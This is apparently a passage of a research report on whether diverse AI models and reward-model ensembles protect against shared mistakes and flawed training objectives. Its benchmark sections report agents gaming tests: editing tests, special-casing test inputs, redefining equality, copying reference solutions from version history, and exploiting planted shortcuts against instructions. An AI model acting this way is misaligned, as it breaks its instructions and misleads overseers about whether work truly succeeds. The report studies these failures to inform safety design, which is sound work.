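*TokenPrint* (2026) compares language models using a fingerprint based on tokens, the word fragments that these models process. Models trained on identical data had an average similarity of 0.349, compared with 0.166 for unrelated models. This does not show that similar models make the same mistakes. The clearest test would be to train models on different data while keeping everything else the same, but none of these studies did this.

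**Shared ancestry.** Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, and the new model can inherit the old one's mistakes. The evidence for this is stronger. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Both are built on the same language model, and one adds the ability to process images. Across the larger leaderboard, pairs of models with the same base architecture agreed on their errors 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs from the same company 6.6 points more often. Nogueira and colleagues' results for votes within one model are an extreme case of this.

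Buyers cannot always tell from the developers' names which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A system that combined them for diversity would in effect have used one model.

**Shared raters.** After initial training, companies usually adjust their models using people's ratings of sample answers. If raters at different companies have similar tastes or follow similar instructions, their models may learn the same bad habits. Spiro lists this as a possible explanation but does not test it. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others in which models trained on human feedback gave less varied answers than other models. That result concerns variety within a single model, so it does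 not show that models from different companies become alike. The evidence for this cause is therefore thin, but it is the cause most closely related to specification errors, because ratings are part of an AI system's specification.

Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agree on their errors more than inaccurate ones do, even when the models come from different companies. On the first leaderboard, their statistical model predicts that two average models from different companies will give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. The prediction rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and falls to about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure.

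If this holds generally, diversity will become less useful as models improve. A less worrying explanation is that accurate models can rule out the absurd options, so when they are wrong they tend to choose the same answer, the most plausible wrong one. The few questions that two accurate models both get wrong are also more likely to be very hard or to have a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences between wrong answers or between questions.

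Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both results can be true because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers were the same, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests. In the programming study, the weaker models shared many simple mistakes that the stronger ones avoided. In one problem, 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow came from four models, and none came from the strongest. The study's twelve models did not include the largest ones available, so it cannot show how much the failures of the very best models overlap.

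Manrique and colleagues report that models of similar ability gave similar answers, whichever company made them. Claude Opus, for example, resembled Gemini more than it resembled Claude Sonnet, which comes from the same company. They take this as a sign of shared competence. But they counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so accurate models would have grouped together even if their mistakes had been unrelated.

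Models with none of these connections would probably still make some of the same mistakes, because some inputs are hard for any system, as some were for the students in the 1986 experiment.

### Measuring diversity from the outside

Since companies rarely publish their training data or the full history of a model, developers would benefit from a way to measure diversity from a model's outputs alone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose one that uses file compression. If two texts have patterns in common, a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs alone. Writing *C*(*x*) for the compressed size of text *x*, and *C*(*xy*) for that of the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

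NCD(*x*, *y*) = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. If they compress to 220 bytes together, the compressor has detected no overlap between them and the distance is 1.

Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models. They calculated the distances between models, then removed the part due to how often each character appeared, which they estimated by scrambling the texts. The remaining distance reflects how the models arrange their text. They then checked whether models that were far apart by this measure shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

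They allowed for the models' accuracy and for how strongly each question attracted other models to the same wrong answer, which deals with part of the problem in Kim and colleagues' measure. The excess of shared errors over chance fell from 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar answer patterns to 0.086 for those with the most different. Similarity in the meaning of the answers did not predict the excess, which was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

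More distant models consistently shared fewer errors, but the relationship was modest. After also allowing for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors averaged −0.216. It was negative on all ten tests but clearly different from zero on only four. The result also depends on correcting for character frequency, because the uncorrected distance was weakly associated with more shared errors. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a vote among distant models does better than a vote among similar ones. Even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce.

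### Premise 1 for AI models

The evidence supports the claim that different AI models share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of one model do. Premise 1 is stronger than this, and it is false for current models in both its strict form, that separately built systems never err on the same input, and its milder form, that they fail independently. For the programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested, using different models gave a little under half the benefit that independence would have given.

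The overlap in mistakes varies so much between pairs of models that an average is a poor guide to any particular system. A company that wants three models to check each other would have to measure how often those three fail together on its own kind of task, even if they come from different suppliers.

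## Training several systems on one flawed objective

Models from different companies already share many mistakes when their instructions are sound. A wrong objective adds to the overlap, because training pushes all of them towards the same wrong behaviour. This weakens the second premise of the argument for diversity, which is that an error in the objective shows up differently in different systems.

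### Why a wrong reward draws systems together

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out different behaviours, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a company trains three summarisers with different architectures and gives each one point for every definite statement. A cautious summary of a report on a pain treatment makes four definite statements and scores 4. A summary that changes every "may" to "does" scores 7. The architecture doesn't affect these scores, so any summariser that tries both styles in training will drift towards the overconfident one.

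As before, let *J̃*(π) be the proxy reward that a policy π collects and *J*(π) its true reward. Let Π*ᵢ* be the set of policies that system *i* could learn. A perfect optimiser learns the policy in Π*ᵢ* with the highest *J̃*. An exploit is a policy that earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designers want. If one exploit has the highest proxy reward of any policy and every system could learn it, perfect optimisers will all learn it. Architecture matters only because it affects which policies a system can learn and how likely training is to find them.

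This also explains why a stronger system can do worse. If a large model can learn every policy a small one can, plus others, its best proxy reward *J̃* is at least as high. Its true reward *J* may be lower, because one of the additional policies may raise *J̃* and reduce *J*.

An incomplete reward, by contrast, may give conflicting figures the same score. Training then favours neither, so architecture, earlier training or chance can lead the summarisers to different answers. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for gaps in an objective than for clear mistakes in it.

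### Larger models and wrong rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an optimiser's strength affects its response to a wrong reward. They built nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing a video game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each wrong reward and also measured the true reward.

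In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. The many cars on the highway then moved faster and the average speed rose, but the average commute became longer because the stopped car never got anywhere.

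The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, networks above a certain size switched to a different behaviour, and the true reward dropped suddenly as the proxy reward jumped. Pan and colleagues also tried longer training, more precise controls and better observations, each in one task, and the true reward again tended to fall.

Some wrong rewards did no harm. In the video game, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also got higher game scores. But some of the agents found a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level, where it could collect this reward indefinitely.

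A company that compared a small traffic controller with a large one would have noticed that they behaved differently. But the small controller behaved well only because it had not learned the exploit, so it would be an unreliable safeguard if the company later improved it. The experiment provides less evidence about architecture, since Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of networks trained by the same method.

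### Different companies' models and the same faulty tests

More recent studies give the same faulty tests to finished models from several companies. The companies did not train the models on these particular tests, so the results show how models pursue a flawed objective within a task, not how training on that objective would change them.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, an altered test might require 3. They instructed the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

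One set of 349 tasks taken from real software repairs contained both the correct tests and the contradictory ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. These rates don't show whether the models passed the same tasks. But even if each model's results were independent of the others', at least two of the three would pass 51.5% of the tasks, so a majority vote would be no safer than a single model.

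The models differed more in how they passed. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for the test inputs, redefined equality, or counted calls so that a function could return different outputs for the same input. A reviewer who compared the programs would see these differences, but an adjudicator that checked only the test results would record only passes. Making the tests read-only blocked Claude Opus 4.1's main exploit but left the other methods available.

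Better instructions made a larger difference than a second model is likely to make. On a simpler set of tasks, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's rate from over 85% to 1%. On the software repairs, letting the model stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents from five companies on statistical problems with planted shortcuts. In one problem, an agent had to predict a number for records from particular users or devices. Each user had a hidden offset that no legitimate method could predict for a new user. But the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could improve its public score by looking up each user's average, which failed on new users.

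In another problem, the training data contained near-copies of the test records, and an agent could copy the answers from them. In the third, the answers were coin flips, so an agent could score consistently above 50% only by fitting its predictions to the public test. AI judges concluded that agents had exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of all runs. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

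Kimi's low rate includes 99 runs, out of 178, in which it recorded no experiments. In the other 79, it exploited the shortcut 46.8% of the time. A system that avoids an exploit because it does little work is not much use as a second version.

Six of the seven agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method in most of the runs with an exploit. An agent that reported such a flaw to its users would help them more than a second agent that also exploited it. But a rule against shortcuts reduced the average exploit rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

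### Whether stronger models always exploit more

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined how AI agents had passed tests of programming and other work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, agents could often find the reference solution in a project's version history and copy it. The table shows the share of passed tasks on which at least one attempt used an exploit of any kind.

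| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The rise fits the view that stronger models are better at finding exploits, and models from two rival companies ended up with similar rates. The fall shows that a more capable model will not necessarily use an exploit. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%, so the fall is not simply due to the latest models passing fewer of the easily exploited tasks. But Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to version histories and the internet, so they cannot say how much of either change came from the models themselves.

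Training may affect exploit rates more than model size does. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A review, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. The review treats the difference as suggestive and does not conclude from such results that larger models generally exploit more.

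### When diversity still helps

Diversity can still help if some systems fail to find an exploit, or find it but do not use it. If each of three systems independently uses an exploit with probability *f*, a majority vote helps only if *f* is below one half. The same condition applies to the infusion pumps built on a misreading of an ambiguous requirement.

A company may instead pick the system with the highest score on the flawed objective. One system with the exploit is then enough to win, and the probability of choosing it rises to 1 − (1 − *f*)³. The average rates that Prasad and colleagues found for their three shortcuts show how much the choice matters:

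| Shortcut | One system uses it | A majority of three uses it | The highest scorer of three uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a user's average | 82.5% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| Copying from near-identical records | 72.5% | 81.5% | 97.9% |
| Fitting predictions to random answers | 16.3% | 7.1% | 41.4% |

The last two columns assume that the systems act independently and that the exploit always gives the highest score. A majority vote would help only with the last shortcut. In every case, choosing the highest scorer would be worse than using one system, because three systems would be searching for the exploit.

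It is also hard to know in advance which systems will miss an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted flaws and found that a model's behaviour with one flaw did not predict its behaviour with another. Even among flaws of the same type, some were much easier to find and use.

### Learning a reward from judgements

Developers cannot write a formula for a good summary, so they often train a reward model on people's judgements. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers can then use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning. They can also have the language model write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n*.

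The reward model only approximates the raters' preferences. A modest search for high scores usually finds better answers, but a longer search also finds answers that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while answer quality stops improving or falls. Developers often limit it with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, but this restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

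An ensemble of reward models should help if an answer that fools one of them does not fool the rest. The result depends on how developers combine the scores. Suppose three reward models, or judges, score three summaries:

| Summary | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | 7 | 6 |
| Fools one judge | 12, 5, 5 | 7.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

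Of the first two summaries, the one that fools a single judge has the higher mean, because its extreme score outweighs its other two. The honest summary has the higher median and minimum. If the third summary is also available, it scores highest under every rule.

Another rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. With *k* judges that give scores *Rᵢ* and have a mean score of *R̄*, the combined score is

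*R̄* − λ × (1/*k*) Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)²,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, the honest summary scores 6.6 and the one that fools a single judge scores only 1.9. The summary that fools all three still scores 9, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

The minimum guards against overrating as long as one judge does not overrate the answer, but it lets one harsh judge reject a good answer. A good summary with scores of 8, 8 and 3 would rank below a mediocre one with three scores of 4. The median avoids this problem but fails when two of the three judges overrate an answer.

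### Two early experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum and the mean with a penalty. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. They trained five smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. The five started from the same language model and differed only in their random seeds, which determined the starting values of the part that produced the score and the order of the training data.

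In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They selected the best of up to 12,500 answers and measured its quality with the gold model. Ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum or the penalised mean did not.

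With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model stopped it with little loss of quality. Stopping it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably.

These are strong results against random mistakes, but the experiment could not test a wrong specification, because the gold model both supplied the training labels and judged the results. Its bias could not be detected this way, just as an error in a specification cannot be detected by an oracle written from that same specification. The reversed labels were random, so averaging over enough examples could partly correct them, but averaging does not remove a bias that all the raters share.

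In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a more varied set of reward models on human preferences. They pretrained five versions of a language model on a large body of general text, each with a different random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the preference data, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

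The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on answers similar to the training data, but they differed much more when choosing the best of several new answers. On two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time. Training a language model on one reward model's scores increased the disagreement.

To measure the benefit, Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles to pick summaries of online posts. They counted how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model:

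| Reward models used | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining seed gave more than twice the gain of varying the fine-tuning seed. Changing the pretraining seed changes both a model's starting values and the sample of text it learns from. The rule for combining the scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, the minimum was generally worse, and cautious rules had a small advantage only with the smaller models.

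This differs from the result with noisy labels in the first experiment. One possible reason is that Eisenstein and colleagues searched at most 64 answers for each prompt, while Coste and colleagues searched thousands, which created many more chances for the highest mean score to go to an answer that one reward model greatly overrated.

### Mistakes that survive an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the language models' answers that no human rater had asked for. They found five that remained when they trained the models against an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds.

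A chat assistant trained for helpfulness began to write about half of its answers as lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the answers that raters had preferred and those they had rejected, so the raters' choices gave no reason to favour lists. Three of the five reward models favoured them anyway, so averaging the five did not correct the problem.

Summaries of online posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original text. In this task, raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both tendencies. The third task rewarded news summaries for agreeing with their source. These summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers, which made them harder to contradict.

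The news task is the clearest case of a flawed objective, because it rewarded factual agreement without requiring useful detail. Ensembles helped least on this task, and the kind of seed made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model led to the same simple strategy of writing less.

The lists are evidence against relying too much on diversity even when the objective is merely incomplete. The preference data gave little information about answers made up mostly of lists, so the reward models could have differed in how they scored them, but most scored them in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's estimates can reflect uncertainty about close choices but often understate it for answers very different from the training data. Optimisation tends to lead to such unfamiliar answers.

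The choice of evaluator affected how much over-optimisation the experiments revealed. The usual evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. A different model, not trained on those preferences, detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

All these reward models are small and old by current standards, but the finding about shared mistakes does not depend on their weakness, since better reward models would learn their raters' biases more accurately.

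### How many judges an ensemble is worth

A recent preprint by Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, gives a mathematical account of how shared errors limit an ensemble. Each judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. Suppose there are *J* judges whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *J* variances of σ² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by *J*² gives the variance of the average error *ē*:

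Var(*ē*) = σ²(1/*J* + ((*J* − 1)/*J*)ρ).

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance falls to σ²/*J*. With identical errors, ρ is 1 and the variance stays at σ², however many judges there are. In general, *J* correlated judges reduce the variance as much as

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ = 0.5, five judges count as 5/3, or about 1.67. Twenty count as 1.90, and even infinitely many would count as only 2.

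Each judge's error can be split into a part *c* that all the judges share and a part *u* of its own. If these parts are independent, the average error of *J* judges has variance Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*. Adding judges reduces only the second term, just as adding versions of the pump software reduced only the coding failures.

### How search uses up the benefit

When a language model writes *K* answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score, it tends to pick an answer with a large positive error. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how large this effect can be. If *zₖ* is the ensemble's error on answer *k*, then for any positive λ

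E[max *zₖ*] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ E[exp(λ*zₖ*)] ≤ (log *K*)/λ + λ*v*/2,

where log is the natural logarithm. The second step assumes that large errors are no more common than they would be in a normal distribution with variance *v*. Choosing λ = √(2 log *K* / *v*) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives the bound

E[max *zₖ*] ≤ √(2*v* log *K*).

On average, therefore, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most this bound, plus any constant amount by which the judges overrate every answer to the prompt. The chosen answer is, on average, worse than the best of the *K* answers by at most twice the bound. If the errors are normally distributed, *v* is the variance of the average error. Otherwise, *v* may need to be larger.

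If infinitely many judges with ρ = 0.5 choose among 10,000 answers, then *v* = σ²/2 and the bound is √(σ² log 10,000), or about 3.03σ. A single judge choosing among 100 answers has *v* = σ² and a bound of √(2σ² log 100), which is also about 3.03σ. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 therefore cancels all the improvement in the bound from adding infinitely many judges. Equal bounds don't guarantee equal errors, but they show why an ensemble that looks safe with a short search may not be safe with a long one.

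Afrin and Shihab first checked these formulas with simulated normal errors in 120 settings, and no average exceeded its bound. This confirms that their calculations work when the assumptions hold, but not that real judges meet those assumptions. They then measured real reward models and found that a panel of four from three model families was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. They also cite a study by Kohli, in which nine leading models from seven families were worth about two independent votes.

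Their most careful comparison used five reward models, and every smaller combination of them, to choose among up to 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.8 percentage points. It also clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers.

Choosing answers by the plain mean of the five judges' scores gave a correct answer to 10.0% of the problems. The minimum, a penalised mean and a weighted mean each reached 10.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At least one of the available answers was correct for 36.7% of the problems, so every rule missed most of the problems it could have got right. This test is a weak guide to current systems, because the model writing the answers was very small and solved only about 3% of the problems without judges to choose among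 its answers.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

It would be useful to detect a shared error from the judges' scores, but Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let *q* be the true quality of an answer and *eⱼ* the error of judge *j*, so that the judge's score is *q* + *eⱼ*. Now add any amount *h* to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error. The score becomes

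(*q* + *h*) + (*eⱼ* − *h*) = *q* + *eⱼ*,

exactly as before. The amount *h* can differ from one answer to another, as long as it averages zero across the answers to a prompt. Every statistic that depends only on the scores also stays the same, including any measure of disagreement.

The summary with scores of 9, 9 and 9 may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 5 and have a confident tone that led every judge to score it 4 points too high. Judges with the same weakness would add more nines in either case, so telling the two cases apart requires another source of evidence.

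Researchers often use a stronger AI judge as that source, but its mistakes look like errors that all the other judges share. If the stronger judge underrates an answer by 2 points, every accurate judge will appear to overrate it by 2. If the stronger judge's errors have variance τ² and are uncorrelated with those of the ensemble, the measured variance of the ensemble's average error is too high by τ².

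Two outside sources can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in simulations but found it hard to achieve with real models. The scores of two outside judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems. The correlation was −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the correct answer is much less clear, so the judges tended to rank those answers in opposite orders.

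## Disagreement as a sign of an incomplete objective

Votes and average scores fail when most of the systems are wrong. A more modest method, which doesn't need a correct majority, is to give all the systems the same input and, if the outputs differ, stop and ask the people who commissioned the work what they want. Engineers already do this with conventional programs in back-to-back testing.

If summarisers print different injury figures for the accident report, for example, the company learns that its instructions need another rule.

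### How often versions disagree

Suppose that an instruction has two possible readings and that a fraction θ of all the versions that teams might build follow the wrong one. If *n* versions choose independently, all of them misread the instruction with probability θⁿ, and all of them read it correctly with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Otherwise they disagree, so

P(disagreement) = 1 − θⁿ − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

| Share of versions that misread the instruction | Three versions disagree | Ten versions disagree |
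|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 97% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When 90% of versions misread the instruction, a majority vote among three is wrong 97% of the time, while comparing the three reveals the problem 27% of the time. Adding versions makes the vote wrong more often but makes the comparison more likely to reveal the problem. But a 95% chance of detection requires 29 versions, or 299 if 99% of versions misread the instruction. If every version follows the infusion pump's 200 mg limit, it belongs in the bottom row, and no number of versions will expose it.

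These figures apply to an input that the unclear instruction affects. Testing more inputs raises the chance of including one. Once one is included, similar inputs add little, because a version that interprets the instruction one way will probably do so every time. The versions' independence also matters, because three models built on the same base model may behave almost like one version.

### Many models can fit the same data

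Training examples, like a requirements document, can leave gaps. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed, then determine which model the developers get.

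D'Amour and colleagues looked for this problem in systems for recognising images, analysing medical scans, processing language and making predictions from health records. In every field they found models that scored similarly on ordinary tests but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a particular behaviour.

They contrast this with cases where the training data conflict with the intended use. Doctors sometimes draw ink around skin lesions they consider cancerous. Their judgement may rest on information that the photograph does not contain, so a model has to use the ink to get the best possible score. Two models trained the same way should then share this defect. This report calls those photographs a wrong specification and underspecified data an incomplete one.

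### Training models to disagree

If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can label them all correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. These two solutions would give different labels to a cow in a desert, but the training set has no such photograph. Several classifiers trained with different seeds may all learn the background, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest cue that works.

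Two groups of researchers therefore trained models to differ on purpose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis:

1. Collect labelled training photographs and unlabelled ones from the setting where the classifier will work.
2. Train one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must classify the training photographs correctly.
3. During training, penalise the heads if one head's answers on the unlabelled photographs help to predict another's.
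4. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads differ most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
5. Keep the head that best matches those labels.

The training minimises

Σ *L*(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σ *I*(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σ *R*(*fᵢ*).

Here *L*(*fᵢ*) is the error of head *i* on the training data, and *I*(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data. The mutual information is zero when one head's answers don't help predict the other's. *R*(*fᵢ*) is an optional penalty that stops a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. Rewarding disagreement directly would be less useful, because one head could always give the opposite of another's answer while relying on the same cue.

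Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. They removed every training picture in which the background did not match the bird, then measured each method's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%, while DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%. Using extra labels to choose between the two ordinary models gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. A few extra labels therefore help only if at least one of the trained models is good.

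Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained their models one after another, in a method called D-BAT. The first model learns in the usual way. The second must fit the same training data but incurs a penalty for agreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled examples. If there are two classes, and the models give one of them probabilities *p* and *q*, the penalty for each example is

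−log[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

If both models give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

In one experiment with handwritten digits, each digit had its own colour during training but a random colour during testing. An ordinary model relied on colour and recognised 12.3% of the digits, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing. The better of two D-BAT models recognised 90.2%. On photographs of everyday objects, where no single shortcut was as dominant, D-BAT barely changed a single model's accuracy.

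These experiments are several years old and used small classifiers, so they are weak evidence about today's language models. Both methods need unlabelled examples that break the usual pattern, such as cows on sand. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a poor choice of examples can create a new shortcut. If the second model can easily tell these examples from the training data, it can agree with the first model on the training data and disagree on the examples without learning a better cue.

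Lee and colleagues note that the heads they train will not differ if only one solution fits the training data. If raters consistently prefer confident summaries, every head must score those summaries higher to match the ratings.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A single system can also compare several possible objectives. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

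In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with only these two kinds of terrain in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not penalise, and the shortest route goes through it.

Inverse reward design would handle this in four steps:

1. The robot starts with many candidate reward functions, which give lava different values.
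2. It works out how it would behave in Alice's original setting if it followed her stated reward.
3. It estimates how likely each candidate is to be what Alice wants, on the assumption that she chose a reward that works well in that setting.
4. In the new setting, it picks the route with the best result under the least favourable of the likely candidates.

In the third step, *r* is a candidate and *r̃* is the stated reward. The probability that a designer who wants *r* would write *r̃* is proportional to exp(β*V*), where *V* is the average amount of *r* that a robot following *r̃* would collect in the original setting. A larger β represents a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then converts these probabilities into a probability for each candidate.

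The original setting has no lava, so the value of lava doesn't affect *V*, and Alice's reward gives no information about it. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. One route takes four steps and crosses a square of lava, while another takes eight steps and goes around it.

| Value of the lava square | Route through the lava | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
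| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| +20 | 26 | 2 |
| Worst case | −14 | 2 |

A robot that takes the stated reward literally values lava at 0 and goes through it, while a cautious robot compares the worst cases and goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the disadvantage shown in the third row, which is that the cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that was valuable, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions instead of always being cautious.

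In simulations, the cautious robot usually avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no separate signal for lava. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in the original setting, but one registered lava as the target. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors' readings matched. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that recognised only the familiar terrains.

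The method needs at least one candidate reward that is close to the true one. It also assumes that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones, and that their reward works reasonably well in the setting they had in mind. If a company rewards overconfident summaries, the last assumption fails because the mistake affects ordinary reports as well as unusual ones, and the method would probably infer that the company wants overconfidence.

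### Whether disagreement tracks error

Disagreement is a useful warning only if systems differ most where they are most likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with reward models that compared summaries. They built each ensemble from copies of one pre-trained language model, giving each copy a different randomly initialized final layer and training it on a different sample of people's choices between two summaries.

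They first used the ensemble to decide which choices between summaries to learn from. It could select 4,096 pairs from a pool of about 93,000, and one method picked those on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly selected pairs.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with a model trained on all the ratings. This gave them the exact probability that each summary would be preferred, so they could measure the ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

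They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models with different pretraining seeds make better ensembles, which supports this explanation. The earlier study used small models and a narrow task, so the correlation could be higher for other systems. It could also be lower for specification errors, because the model that replaced the raters had learned from their choices and would share any bias in them.

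### AI-written code and silent instructions

Recent studies of AI-written code show more directly what happens when instructions leave something out. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) had language models rewrite popular Python libraries under written specifications, then tested the rewrites with the original libraries' human-written tests, which the models had not seen.

| Module | Human-written tests passed | What the specification left open |
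|---|---|---|
| yaml | 67 of 67 | Very little |
| dotenv | 53 of 56 | A few unusual cases |
| markdown | 80 of 110 | Ambiguous or extended syntax |
| retry | 7 of 36 | Names, types and ways of calling the code |
| filelock | 0 of 13 | Names, types and ways of calling the code |

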